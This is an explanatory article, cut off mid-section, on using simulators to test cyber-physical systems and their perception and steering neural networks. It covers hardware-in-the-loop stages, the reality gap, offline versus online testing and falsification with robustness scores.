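# Using simulators to assure the safety of cyber-physical systems and to test their neural networks

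## Why cyber-physical systems are tested in simulation

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include a car with automatic emergency braking, a fly-by-wire aircraft, a group of lifts in an office tower and a planetary rover. Engineers test much of this software against a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings behave and, where needed, what its sensors would record. Engineers first did this for control software that takes in a few measured numbers, such as speed or pressure. They now also do it for neural networks that interpret camera images, where a simulator's output is much harder to check.

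The controller is the part of the software that issues commands. The physical process it acts on, such as a chemical reaction or a braking car, is called the plant. Controller and plant form a closed loop. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as brakes or motors carry out the command, which changes the plant and therefore the next measurements.

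Because of this feedback, a recorded list of inputs makes a poor test. If the controller brakes a little harder than it did in the recording, the car should be slower at the next step, but the recording still contains the old speed. A closed-loop test needs the real plant or a simulation of it, so that the inputs respond to the controller's actions. Errors can also take a long time to surface. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a lift-dispatching system from the manufacturer Orona in which one simulated test may cover a whole day, with thousands of passenger arrivals before a failure appears.

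### From a model to a whole vehicle

Developers usually start by simulating everything, then swap in real parts in stages, naming each stage after what they have put "in the loop". According to *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins* (2021), thousands of companies work with these stages, and industry had by then relied on them for over 20 years. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Arrieta, 2025) describes the sequence up to the hardware stage. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, adds the vehicle stage.

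| Stage | Controller | Plant and surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-in-the-loop (MiL) | A model of the control law, in floating-point arithmetic | Equations on a computer |
| Software-in-the-loop (SiL) | The executable code, on a developer's computer | Equations on a computer |
| Processor-in-the-loop (PiL) | The same code, compiled for the target processor and running on it | Equations on a connected computer |
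| Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) | The electronic control unit with its operating system, drivers and communications | A model that runs in real time on dedicated electronics |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | The control software and hardware, connected to a whole vehicle | The real vehicle, with partly or wholly simulated surroundings |

The labels are less precise than the table suggests. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a label alone does not specify which components are simulated, so two "hardware-in-the-loop" results may come from quite different test rigs.

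An emergency braking example shows what each stage can detect. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can decelerate it at 8 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 m to stop. Suppose the controller computes this distance, adds a margin of 1 m, and brakes fully once the obstacle is 26 m away.

At the model stage, the controller is a diagram or a few formulas, and the plant is a pair of equations for speed and position. The simulated car stops 1 m short of the obstacle. Engineers can find faults in the control law itself at this stage. For example, a designer who typed v/2a in place of v²/2a would get a stopping distance of 1.25 m and an immediate crash. They can also find badly tuned feedback loops, whose output signals oscillate or grow without limit. As Arrieta describes, engineers keep the results of this stage to compare with those of later stages.

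At the software stage, a tool turns the floating-point model into code, and the arithmetic changes. Many embedded processors use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores values as whole numbers with an implied binary point, so every variable has a hard upper limit. An unsigned 16-bit number with eight bits after the point cannot hold anything above 255.996. The value v² = 400 would wrap round to 144, and the computed stopping distance would fall from 25 m to 9 m. The car would start to brake 10 m from the obstacle and hit it at about 15.5 m/s. Tests of the floating-point model would not reveal this error.

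Mistakes between components also belong to this stage. *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) gives the example of satellite software whose components use different measurement systems. In the car, a function that takes speed in metres per second but receives 72 km/h as "72" would compute a stopping distance of 324 m and brake far too early.

The processor stage has the narrower purpose of finding faults that the compiler introduced. The developers compile the same code for the chip used in the product and feed it the same inputs. Arrieta notes that many teams skip this stage and go straight to the hardware.

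Before the hardware stage, the simulation can pause while the controller computes. Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2026), in *From Code to Road*, ran the driving simulator CARLA this way during development, advancing the simulated clock only after the driving software had finished its calculations. At the hardware stage, the plant model runs in real time without pausing. The control unit shares its processor among several tasks and its messages queue on a communication bus, which can delay its commands. If the brake command leaves 0.1 s late, the car travels another 20 × 0.1 = 2 m at full speed, needs 27 m in all to stop, and reaches the obstacle at 4 m/s. This can happen even though the control law and the code are correct and passed every earlier stage.

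A delay of that size is ordinary. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites figures for automatic braking at 120 km/h in which the system takes 170 ms just to sense that it must brake. By then the car has travelled 5.7 m. The average delay can also mislead. According to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026), stability in racing often depends more on the rare worst delays than on the average. In the braking example too, the car travels only 0.4 m during a typical delay of 20 ms, which is within the margin, so a unit that occasionally takes 100 ms would pass most runs of the test.

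For the vehicle stage, Wu and colleagues took the wheels off a Volkswagen ID Buzz and coupled the car to a test bench that supplied rolling resistance and steering forces. The car stood still in the laboratory while its virtual copy drove in CARLA. Unlike the earlier stages, they write, this one can expose delays in the vehicle's network, the scheduling of the software that passes messages between programs, actuator dynamics, and any difference between the real vehicle and its model.

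Brakes illustrate actuator dynamics because their pressure takes time to build. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, model this build-up as a lag with a time constant of 150 ms, which they consider typical of production hydraulic brakes. In the example, such a lag adds about 2.9 m to the stopping distance. A team that left the lag out of its plant model would not discover the extra distance until it tested the real brakes.

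### Why simulation became routine

The most practical reason is that simulation lets testing start before the real machine exists, since control software and the machine it controls are often developed in parallel. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (2019) describes how the aircraft manufacturer Embraer ran a detailed model of a fighter plane in real time and connected it to real equipment. It also describes a test of a complete system before the physical motor was available. Makers of jet and car engines similarly connect the engine's control unit to a simulated engine and develop most of the software there.

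Engineers can also push a simulated engine past its limits without damaging a real one, or cut off a sensor during a run to see how the control unit responds. In flight control, test pilots try out new control laws in a simulator, where they can restart after a design error. Tests of real road vehicles can endanger other people, so they may need workarounds that a simulator does not. In *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks*, Nguyen, Rahman and Morris (2022) tested a braking system on a real car with the camera mounted on a bar that stuck out from the car's side, so that the pedestrian could appear straight ahead of the camera while standing clear of the car's path.

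Simulations can also run in parallel. Karjol and Alawneh randomly varied a car's initial speed, mass, drag and tyre friction, and the slope of the road, and an embedded automotive computer simulated about 25,000 emergency stops in 530 ms. No proving ground could supply that many stops for each candidate setting of a braking system. With an average speed of 30 m/s and gentler braking than in the example above, the mean stopping distance was 79.2 m. A system that braked at that distance would still collide in about 47% of cases, and it would need 111.1 m to reduce the risk to 1%.

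That speed comes from a very simple model, and detailed simulators are far slower. Arrieta cites single industrial simulations that take up to an hour, two driving case studies in which one simulated minute took ten minutes to run, and a set of 20 realistic tests that ran for about 8.2 hours. These run times add up because, in Arrieta's experience with industrial partners, teams repeat the same tests several times at every stage, since a change as small as a new task priority can break something that worked before. Still, a team can re-run a suite overnight, whereas few organisations could repeat a campaign of road tests after every software change.

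Repeatability is the other traditional reason to test in simulation, but it has become less dependable. The same inputs should produce the same run, so that an engineer can replay a failure and find its cause. Valle and colleagues explain that realistic simulators often don't behave this way, because small differences in rounding, timing and the order of parallel computations accumulate until two runs of the same test diverge, sometimes enough to produce opposite verdicts. They cite measurements by Amini and colleagues on automated-driving tests, where the milder form of this flakiness affected between 4% and 68% of tests, depending on the configuration, and the more severe form affected up to 74%. A single pass or failure on such a simulator is weak evidence, so engineers have to repeat runs and compare the results statistically.

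According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), recent UN regulations for automated driving functions accept virtual tests as evidence for approval if the tester validates them against physical tests.

### What test driving can prove by itself

Another reason to use simulation is the amount of real-world testing needed to show that severe failures are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

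Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate lies below p, the tester needs n large enough that a car with rate p would get through unscathed only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p. The required distance is therefore about 3/p.

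Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives a required distance of about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

By comparison, Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 98.6% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet with ten times that rate would have about an 87% chance. The absence of deaths therefore provided almost no information about the fleet's risk of fatal crashes. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles,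 the same formula gives a required distance of just under 4 million miles.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, since a single death during testing would raise the figure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Both figures assume that the car stays the same, but developers change their software constantly, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that such changes can require new evidence.

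A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a system-safety mailing list, fairly objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take extensive precautions when building such a vehicle, so they start with some justified confidence, and the realistic question is how much the driving adds to it. The contributor grants that strong claims are still hard to prove. If anything, the objection makes simulation more important, since much of that earlier confidence has to come from tests done before the car reaches a road.

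A thousand simulators running in real time at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months, but the result would bound the failure rate only in the simulator's traffic and under its physics. That bound applies to the road only as far as the simulator reproduces whatever causes deaths there. It is probably better to skip the uneventful miles and use the computing time to simulate hazards a driver might meet once in a lifetime.

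### Why engineers could trust a simulated plant

For conventional controllers, that condition could often be met. A braking controller, for example, takes in a distance and a speed. It works the same way whether those numbers come from a road or a simulator, provided they change as they would on the road. The physics of how they change has long been well understood.

The plant model of Karjol and Alawneh is typical. It tracks the car's position, its speed v and the deceleration b that the brakes actually deliver. Written with b as a positive number, the equations are

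dv/dt = −b − (c/m)v² − g sin θ

db/dt = (b_cmd − b)/τ

Here m is the car's mass, c its air-drag coefficient, g the acceleration of gravity, θ the slope of the road, b_cmd the deceleration the controller commands, and τ the brake lag of 0.15 s. Another rule limits braking to what the tyres and the car's weight distribution allow. On a level road, the tyre limit is the friction coefficient times g.

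An engineer can measure nearly every quantity in these equations. A weighbridge gives the mass, a coasting run gives the drag, and braking sharply with an accelerometer on board gives the lag. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches such measurements. The engineer then uses the calibrated model to predict the stopping distance at a new speed, and compares the prediction with the result of a test drive.

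The remaining error is usually small and predictable. If the real brakes are 10% weaker than the model's, the car in the example stops in 27.8 m instead of 25 m, and an engineer can work that out beforehand and widen the margin. The gaps in the model are also easy to list, so its users have a good idea of when to distrust it. Karjol and Alawneh, for example, note that their model leaves out cornering, the rapid pulsing of anti-lock brakes and the fading of hot brakes.

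Even a simple plant needs this work. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, the simulated car and the real one started braking with the same command, 0.4 on the scale of the car's interface, but decelerated at different rates. Nguyen and colleagues suggest measuring the brake torque again or using a more detailed brake model. Both remedies are routine and depend on having a physical quantity to measure.

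Some physical systems are hard to model. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop with 53 participants from research, industry and government, lists friction and slip during contact among the things that remain difficult. It also calls field testing "still the gold standard for robotics". Trust in simulation was therefore always limited, but for a car on a straight, dry road engineers could at least find out where the simulation stopped being reliable.

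### When the input is a camera image

Karjol and Alawneh's model starts when the system begins to brake. They state that it leaves out the perception errors that determine when, or whether, the system brakes.

In many vehicles, the timing of braking now depends on a deep neural network (DNN), a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. It uses numerical settings learned from training examples instead of the hand-written rules of a conventional program. Such a network might take in a camera frame and output the position of each pedestrian in it. The braking controller then receives an estimated distance, with errors that depend on the image.

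Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect on a small scale. They first gave their controller an artificial pedestrian distance, and the car stopped reliably. Then they had a neural network estimate the distance to a real person from a single webcam, drove at about 8 m/s and set the car to stop 5 m away. The simulated car stopped at exactly 5 m. The real car stopped about 1 m closer to the pedestrian, and its brakes rapidly engaged and released. They tentatively attributed both differences to noise in the network's estimates. One comparison from a ten-week project cannot establish much in general. The mismatch in braking may also have contributed, but even careful brake measurements would not have revealed the noise.

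To test such a network in a closed loop, the simulator has to supply images. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million numbers, whereas the conventional controller needed two. It is also harder to know what the simulator must reproduce accurately. Lambertenghi and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system. Engineers know which properties to select for the brakes because the equations contain them, but they have no such list for a trained network. Its output may depend on the texture of a coat or the softness of a shadow, and nobody can say beforehand which differences from a real photograph will affect it.

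The reality gap is the difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart. Conventional controllers had this gap too, for example when a simulated brake coefficient was slightly off, but calibration kept it small. When a neural network processes images, the gap can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the network recognises a simulated pedestrian at 40 m but recognises a real one, in the same place and the same clothes, only at 20 m. The simulated car starts braking at 26 m and stops 1 m short of the pedestrian. The real car can't start braking until 20 m and hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s, even if the brake model matches the real brakes perfectly.

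## What a simulator provides for testing a neural network

### Why a network needs many labelled images

An engineer can check the braking rule from the earlier example by reading its formula. A reviewer cannot check a deep neural network this way, because no single one of its millions of learned numbers stands for "pedestrian". There is also no specification to check it against, because nobody can write down in pixel values what every pedestrian looks like. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) treat automated testing as essential because inspecting the code of such a network cannot reveal how it will behave.

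Each test needs an image and the correct answer for it, which engineers call the ground truth. A network needs many tests because it may find a pedestrian in one image and miss the same person when the sun is lower, whereas a braking formula that works at 20 m/s and at 30 m/s almost certainly works at 25 m/s. Under the 3/p rule from the mileage calculation, a tester needs about 3,000 independent images without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. A separate claim about rain needs another 3,000. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, describe road scenes by 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather and the car's speed, and count more than 2³² (over four billion) combinations of their values.

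When a network is tested on recorded images, people have to supply many of the correct outputs. In semantic segmentation, for example, the network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, so a person has to outline every object in every image. Even a large recording can also lack variety. The public test recording that Ul Haq and colleagues used has 5,614 frames, all from one video shot in sunny weather.

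### From scene parameters to a labelled image

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes an open-source driving simulator that runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. One frame of the braking example shows how such a simulator produces an image together with the correct answers for it.

The tester first sets the scene parameters, such as the town, the car's position and speed, any pedestrians (for example, one 26 m ahead), the traffic density and the weather. The 2017 version of CARLA offered two lighting conditions and nine kinds of weather, for 18 combinations.

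CARLA assembles a 3D scene from these parameters, using a library of models that in 2017 held 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians, all to a common scale. The designers kept the shapes simple so that they would render quickly, and relied on carefully made surface materials for realism. The simulator gives each pedestrian a random outfit and may add an umbrella or a guitar case.

The camera model determines where each object appears in the image. The tester chooses the camera's position, direction and field of view. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the field of view is 90°, the focal length is 960/tan 45° = 960 pixels. An object of height H at distance d is then 960 × H/d pixels high, so a pedestrian 1.8 m tall is about 66 pixels high at 26 m and 43 at 40 m.

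Rendering produces the image that the network receives. For each pixel, the engine finds the nearest surface along that pixel's line of sight and computes a colour from the surface's material, the light falling on it, and any fog in between.

The labels come from the same calculation. Since the engine has already found the surface behind each pixel, it can also store the object's class number. *CARLA2Real* (2024) describes reading these numbers from the engine's stencil buffer, an area of memory that holds one whole number per pixel. The resulting label map lines up with the image exactly, so the 66-pixel pedestrian appears as a silhouette of the same height in the same place. According to *SELMA* (2022), a driving dataset made with CARLA, segmentation labels are "exact and effortless" because every object receives its class when the simulator creates it. Storing the distance instead of the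 class gives a depth map. CARLA also supplies the exact position and bounding box of every moving object.

A program can then score the network without anyone looking at the image. Attaoui and colleagues used AirSim, a Microsoft simulator for cars and drones that likewise returns a label map with each image. They scored a segmentation network by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and the true region divided by their combined area:

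IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigned to the class, FP the number it assigned wrongly, and FN the number it missed. Suppose the label map contains 1,000 pedestrian pixels and the network marks 900 pixels as pedestrian, 800 of them correctly. Then FP is 100, FN is 200, and the IoU is 800/1,100, or about 0.73.

### What control over the scene adds

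In a simulator, a tester can change one factor in a scene at a time. In recordings, darkness tends to come with emptier streets and lit headlights, so a poor score at night has several possible causes. The tester can lower the simulated sun, leave everything else unchanged and render the frame again. If the network then misses a pedestrian it detected before, the change in light caused the miss.

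Simple edits can change some features of a real photograph, such as its colour, but moving the sun or a pedestrian is much harder. Ul Haq and colleagues removed the colour from their recorded images and found that the steering predictions changed by no more than 0.006° on average. They concluded that the colours of their simulated images didn't need to match those of the real ones.

Testers can also use a simulator to create scenes that they can't wait for or stage in the real world. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a child running onto the road. In a simulator, a tester sets the child's starting point, running speed and start time, and can vary all three a thousand times or let a search algorithm choose them. Simulators can also add ordinary objects that a dataset has too few of. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) cites a study in which Bu and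 colleagues used CARLA to generate images of fire hydrants and crosswalks, because their street photographs contained too few. Training on the added images improved detection in real photographs, which is some evidence that the simulated objects resembled real ones in the ways that matter for detection.

Finally, the simulator can respond to the network. CARLA accepts steering, throttle and brake commands, moves the car accordingly and renders the next frame from the new position.

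### The simulator as test oracle

A test oracle is the rule that determines whether an output or behaviour passes or fails. The rule may be a minimum IoU for a single image, but for a moving car it has to be based on what the car did.

Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a network that steers a car. The simulator has the positions of the car and the lane line, so a program can compute the distance between them at every step. The car is more likely to cross the line as this distance shrinks, so the distance also identifies near misses. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists ready-made detectors for collisions and for crossing lane markings, and the collision detector also registers contact with buildings and bushes. In the braking example, the oracle could fail any run with a collision and record the remaining distance in the others.

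The simulator measures a car's drift automatically, but people still choose how much is safe. Ul Haq and colleagues relied on expert knowledge to set the limit at about 1 m from the centre of the lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide that drifts 1 m is about 15 cm over the line. Whether that is a failure depends on what is in the next lane. Ul Haq and colleagues caution that the verdicts are only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the verdict may be wrong for a real car even though the measured distance to the line is exact.

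### Offline and online testing

Offline testing scores a network on a fixed set of inputs, such as photographs or simulated images, so its outputs do not affect the next input. Online testing runs the network in a closed loop and evaluates the behaviour of the whole machine. Most researchers do this in a simulator, though it is possible with a real car.

Offline scores may not reflect safety, because the same error can have very different consequences. Suppose the network detects the pedestrian half a second after the car has passed the 26 m mark. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 10 m in that time, so it starts braking 16 m away and hits the pedestrian at 12 m/s. If the network makes an equally long error on someone standing on the far pavement, the car drives past as it would have done anyway. At 20 frames per second, each error affects ten frames, so in a one-minute recording of 1,200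 frames, the share of correct frames would be 99.2% in both cases.

### Steering networks on real and simulated roads

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often the two kinds of testing disagree for two networks. Ul Haq and colleagues extended the study to a third network in 2021. The figures below come from the 2021 study unless stated otherwise.

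All three networks came from a public challenge by the online school Udacity, and each one turns images from a front camera into a steering angle. Autumn computes how the picture moves between frames, then applies an image network to the result. Chauffeur and Komanda add a network with memory, and Chauffeur's draws on the previous 100 images. Komanda uses the full image, while the other two use a cropped one. The developers trained all three on 33,808 frames from a dashboard camera, with the human driver's steering angle as the correct answer for each frame.

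In the first experiment, the team checked whether simulated images could replace real ones in offline testing. They used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and limited it to conditions that occur in the Udacity test recording. For each of 100 random scenarios, they looked for a stretch of the recording with a similar sequence of steering angles, allowing an average difference of up to 2.5°, and found 92 matches. They then compared a network's average steering error on the simulated and real images in each pair, and called the results consistent if the two errors differed by no more than 2.5°.

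| Network | Average error on the whole real recording | Average difference between real and simulated error | Consistent pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 0.9° | 0.7° | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 1.4° | 2.0° | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 1.0° | 0.6° | 96.7% |

Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones for testing these networks, which seems a little generous. The limit of 2.5° is almost three times Autumn's usual error, so a pair could count as consistent even if the network did far worse in simulation. For Chauffeur, the average difference is larger than the network's usual error on real images. In all of Chauffeur's inconsistent pairs, the error was larger on the simulated image, so testing in the simulator would have produced false alarms, meaning failures that do not occur on the real system. The team tentatively suggests that Chauffeur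 had adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs. The comparison also covers only sunny roads.

The second experiment also compared offline with online results, this time entirely in simulation and with rain, snow and fog. The team chose 90 scenarios so that every pair of attribute values occurred at least once. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and it passed online if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane centre. They chose the offline limit to match the online one. They took 2.7 s as a cautious estimate of driver reaction time, in which a car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 m. If the car points 2.5° off course, it drifts 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or about 1 m, over that distance.

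| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

In nearly all the cases where offline and online results disagreed, the network passed offline but the car drifted too far online. Autumn failed 84% of all scenarios online, and 75% of those it had passed offline. The figures are 80% and 76% for Chauffeur, and 84% and 80% for Komanda. For these networks, passing offline was therefore of almost no use in predicting whether they would pass online.

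A bad offline result was more informative than a good one. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, large offline errors "always" led to severe violations online, but the table contains two exceptions. Both were close to the limits, and the team found that the cars would have drifted further on a longer road. The networks failed most online tests anyway, so even a pattern with no exceptions would be weaker evidence than it seems.

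The exact percentages probably depend a lot on the choice of scenarios. In the 2019 study, which used 50 scenarios, the disagreement was 44% for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In the later study, it was 46% and 63%, in the same direction as before.

Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the pattern to small errors that accumulate. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m. Simple geometry makes this plausible. If the front wheels of a car with 2.7 m between its axles point 1° too far to the left, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 155 m. With no correction, it is 1.5 m off course after 21.5 m, or 2.6 s at 30 km/h. The drift never develops in an offline test because every image comes from a car that someone else is steering properly.

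A drifting car also produces images unlike those in the recording. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving networks, lists this among the structural reasons why offline and online tests disagree. Offline tests use situations an expert driver got into, whereas online tests use situations the network creates. A 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues, which the 2021 study cites, fits this explanation. They too found only a weak correlation, and they strengthened it by adding images from cameras that faced 30° to the left and right.

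The team then looked for conditions where offline testing, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and used a program to look for rules that predict when offline and online results agree. The best rule for predicting agreement, which covered Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside, was right only about 71% of the time. No rule was good enough to justify skipping online tests. They do expect offline testing to be enough for a network that only warns the driver, since its output doesn't steer the car.

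### How later comparisons limit these results

The three steering networks were public entries from a 2016 challenge. Later work on other systems has found a closer link between offline scores and driving performance. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested networks that locate other road users from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They put each of 16 such detectors into the same driving system and had it drive 36 routes in CARLA. Average precision, a standard offline score for detectors, had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions (1 would be a perfect linear relation). Computing the offline scores took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the driving. They also mention a replication of the steering study that found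 a closer relation than the original.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ul Haq and colleagues asked whether passing a scenario offline predicts passing the same scenario online. Schreier and colleagues asked whether offline scores put 16 detectors in roughly the right order after averaging over all the routes, which removes much of the noise. They also computed the offline scores from data logged while the same detectors were driving, so the offline inputs included the situations that each detector had got the car into, which a fixed dataset would lack.

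Their data also support the point about irrelevant objects. When they gave nearby objects more weight in the average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. Its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighting favours cautious systems that complete less of the route.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for planners, which are networks that output the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. One common offline measure is the distance between this path and the one a human driver took. Across seven planners, this distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving performance in CARLA. Smaller distances are better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. With only seven planners, −0.36 is indistinguishable from no correlation.

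A newer offline score from the benchmark NAVSIM did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It checks whether the planned path causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. The planner SafeDrive still came third offline and fifth in the closed loop, despite having the best collision-avoidance score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to closed-loop penalties for driving too slowly. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how each benchmark weighs caution, and a safety engineer might prefer the offline ranking.

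These correlations are imprecise because they come from only seven or eight planners. They do suggest that offline testing has performed poorly mainly when it measures raw prediction error, and that a score designed around the driving task can help choose which networks to test online. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats even the better offline scores as proxy evidence and recommends reporting at least one closed-loop result alongside them.

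### Where the free labels run out

A simulator provides ground truth only for the tasks its developers had in mind. CARLA's label map had 12 classes in 2017 and, according to *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025), 27 in a later version. If a network has to tell ambulances from other vans and the simulator has only one class for both, someone has to extend the simulator before testing it on that task.

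MathWorks' *Apply Semantic Segmentation Labels to Custom Scenes* warns that the company's simulated camera outputs no segmentation labels for lane markings, even if the user assigns them a class. Someone testing a lane-detection network would get images with visible lane lines but no labels to check the network's output against. Objects without an assigned class are labeled 0, for "none", so a network that correctly detects a pedestrian with no assigned class will be scored as wrong. The label maps in Project AirSim also depend on assigned numbers.

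A label can also describe the scene accurately but be unsuitable for testing a network. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* describes "ghost" boxes around objects that a building hides from the camera. The object exists in the simulated town, but no network could find it in the image, so each ghost box would count as a miss. The remedy is to keep a box only if the label map shows pixels of that object inside it. CARLA also supplied no boxes for some stationary objects, so *CARLA2Real* derived them from the label map and a simulated lidar.

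Steering may not have a single correct answer. PreScan computes the steering angle from the course of the road, which gives a smooth curve, whereas the human driver in the Udacity recording made constant small corrections. Both kept the car in its lane. An offline test against either set of angles penalises a network that drives acceptably in a different way, while an online test measures only where the car went.

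Many settings have no good simulator. Attaoui and colleagues report from their work with industry that high-fidelity simulators are lacking for car interiors, where networks look for drowsy drivers or children left alone, and for the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. A simulator of a car interior could supply the exact position of a driver's eyelid, but a person would still have to decide which positions count as drowsy, because drowsiness is not a property of the 3D scene.

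Even for roads, the available scenes are limited. AirSim's streets resemble American residential areas and look very different from European towns. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) lists left-hand traffic as a new feature, eight years after the simulator first appeared. Attaoui and colleagues had to build their own simulator for Mars. They modelled rocks, bedrock, sand and soil with textures based on real images from the planet, and added craters, cliffs and valleys. They had to do this work before the simulator could label each new image automatically. Some testing methods need no ground truth, but they can check only part of what a labelled test checks.

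## Searching a simulator for inputs that make the network fail

A simulator can label any scene a tester chooses, but there are billions of possible scenes, so the tester must choose which to run. Random selection wastes most runs on scenes the network handles easily. Testers can instead use an optimiser to select each new scene based on how badly the system did in earlier ones. Control engineers call this falsification, and they applied it to conventional controllers before anyone applied it to neural networks.

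### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. The engineer rewrites the requirement as a score that is positive when the system meets it and negative when it doesn't. An optimiser then varies the inputs to push the score below zero.

For the requirement "always stay more than 2 m from the car ahead", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2. Runs with smallest distances of 5 m, 2.5 m and 1.8 m score 3, 0.5 and −0.2, so only the 1.8 m run violates the requirement. Unlike a pass/fail result, the score also distinguishes the two passing runs. The 2.5 m run came closer to failing, so inputs similar to those of that run are a better place to look for a failure.

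Engineers call such a score the robustness of the run. They often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, which comes with rules for computing the score. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. If d(t) is the distance to the car ahead and g(t) the distance to the destination, then over a run of 60 s:

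always d(t) > 2 has the score min (d(t) − 2)

eventually g(t) < 1 has the score max (1 − g(t))

A car that never came closer than 2.5 m to the one ahead and stopped 0.2 m from its destination scores 0.5 and 0.8, so its score for both requirements together is 0.5. If one requirement concerns a distance and the other a speed, the engineer has to rescale the scores first, or the choice of units will determine which requirement the optimiser works on.

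The late brake command from the earlier example shows how the optimiser uses these scores. The controller starts braking 1 m before it has to, but its command leaves 0.1 s late, so a car travelling at v metres per second stops 1 − 0.1v metres short of the obstacle. Tests at 5 and 8 m/s both pass, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Because the score falls as speed rises, the optimiser tries higher speeds, and at 12 m/s the score is −0.2, which is a collision.

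A search that ends without a negative score does not rule out a violation, because the optimiser may have settled in a local minimum, where every small change raises the score, and missed a violation elsewhere.

The same kind of score works for a complete driving system. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) use four such scores: unplanned lane departures, the smallest distance to another car, the smallest distance to the pavement or a fixed object, and the distance left to the destination. They count any distance under 0.5 m as a collision, and they count a car as failing to arrive if it ends more than 1 m from its destination.

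### A genetic algorithm, step by step

An optimiser can vary the inputs of a conventional controller directly because there are only a few. If it varied the 6.2 million numbers in a camera image, it would mostly produce patterns that no camera records, and nobody could tell whether the pedestrian label still applied. Testers therefore have the optimiser vary the simulator's scene parameters, and it uses the network's score on each resulting image to guide the search.

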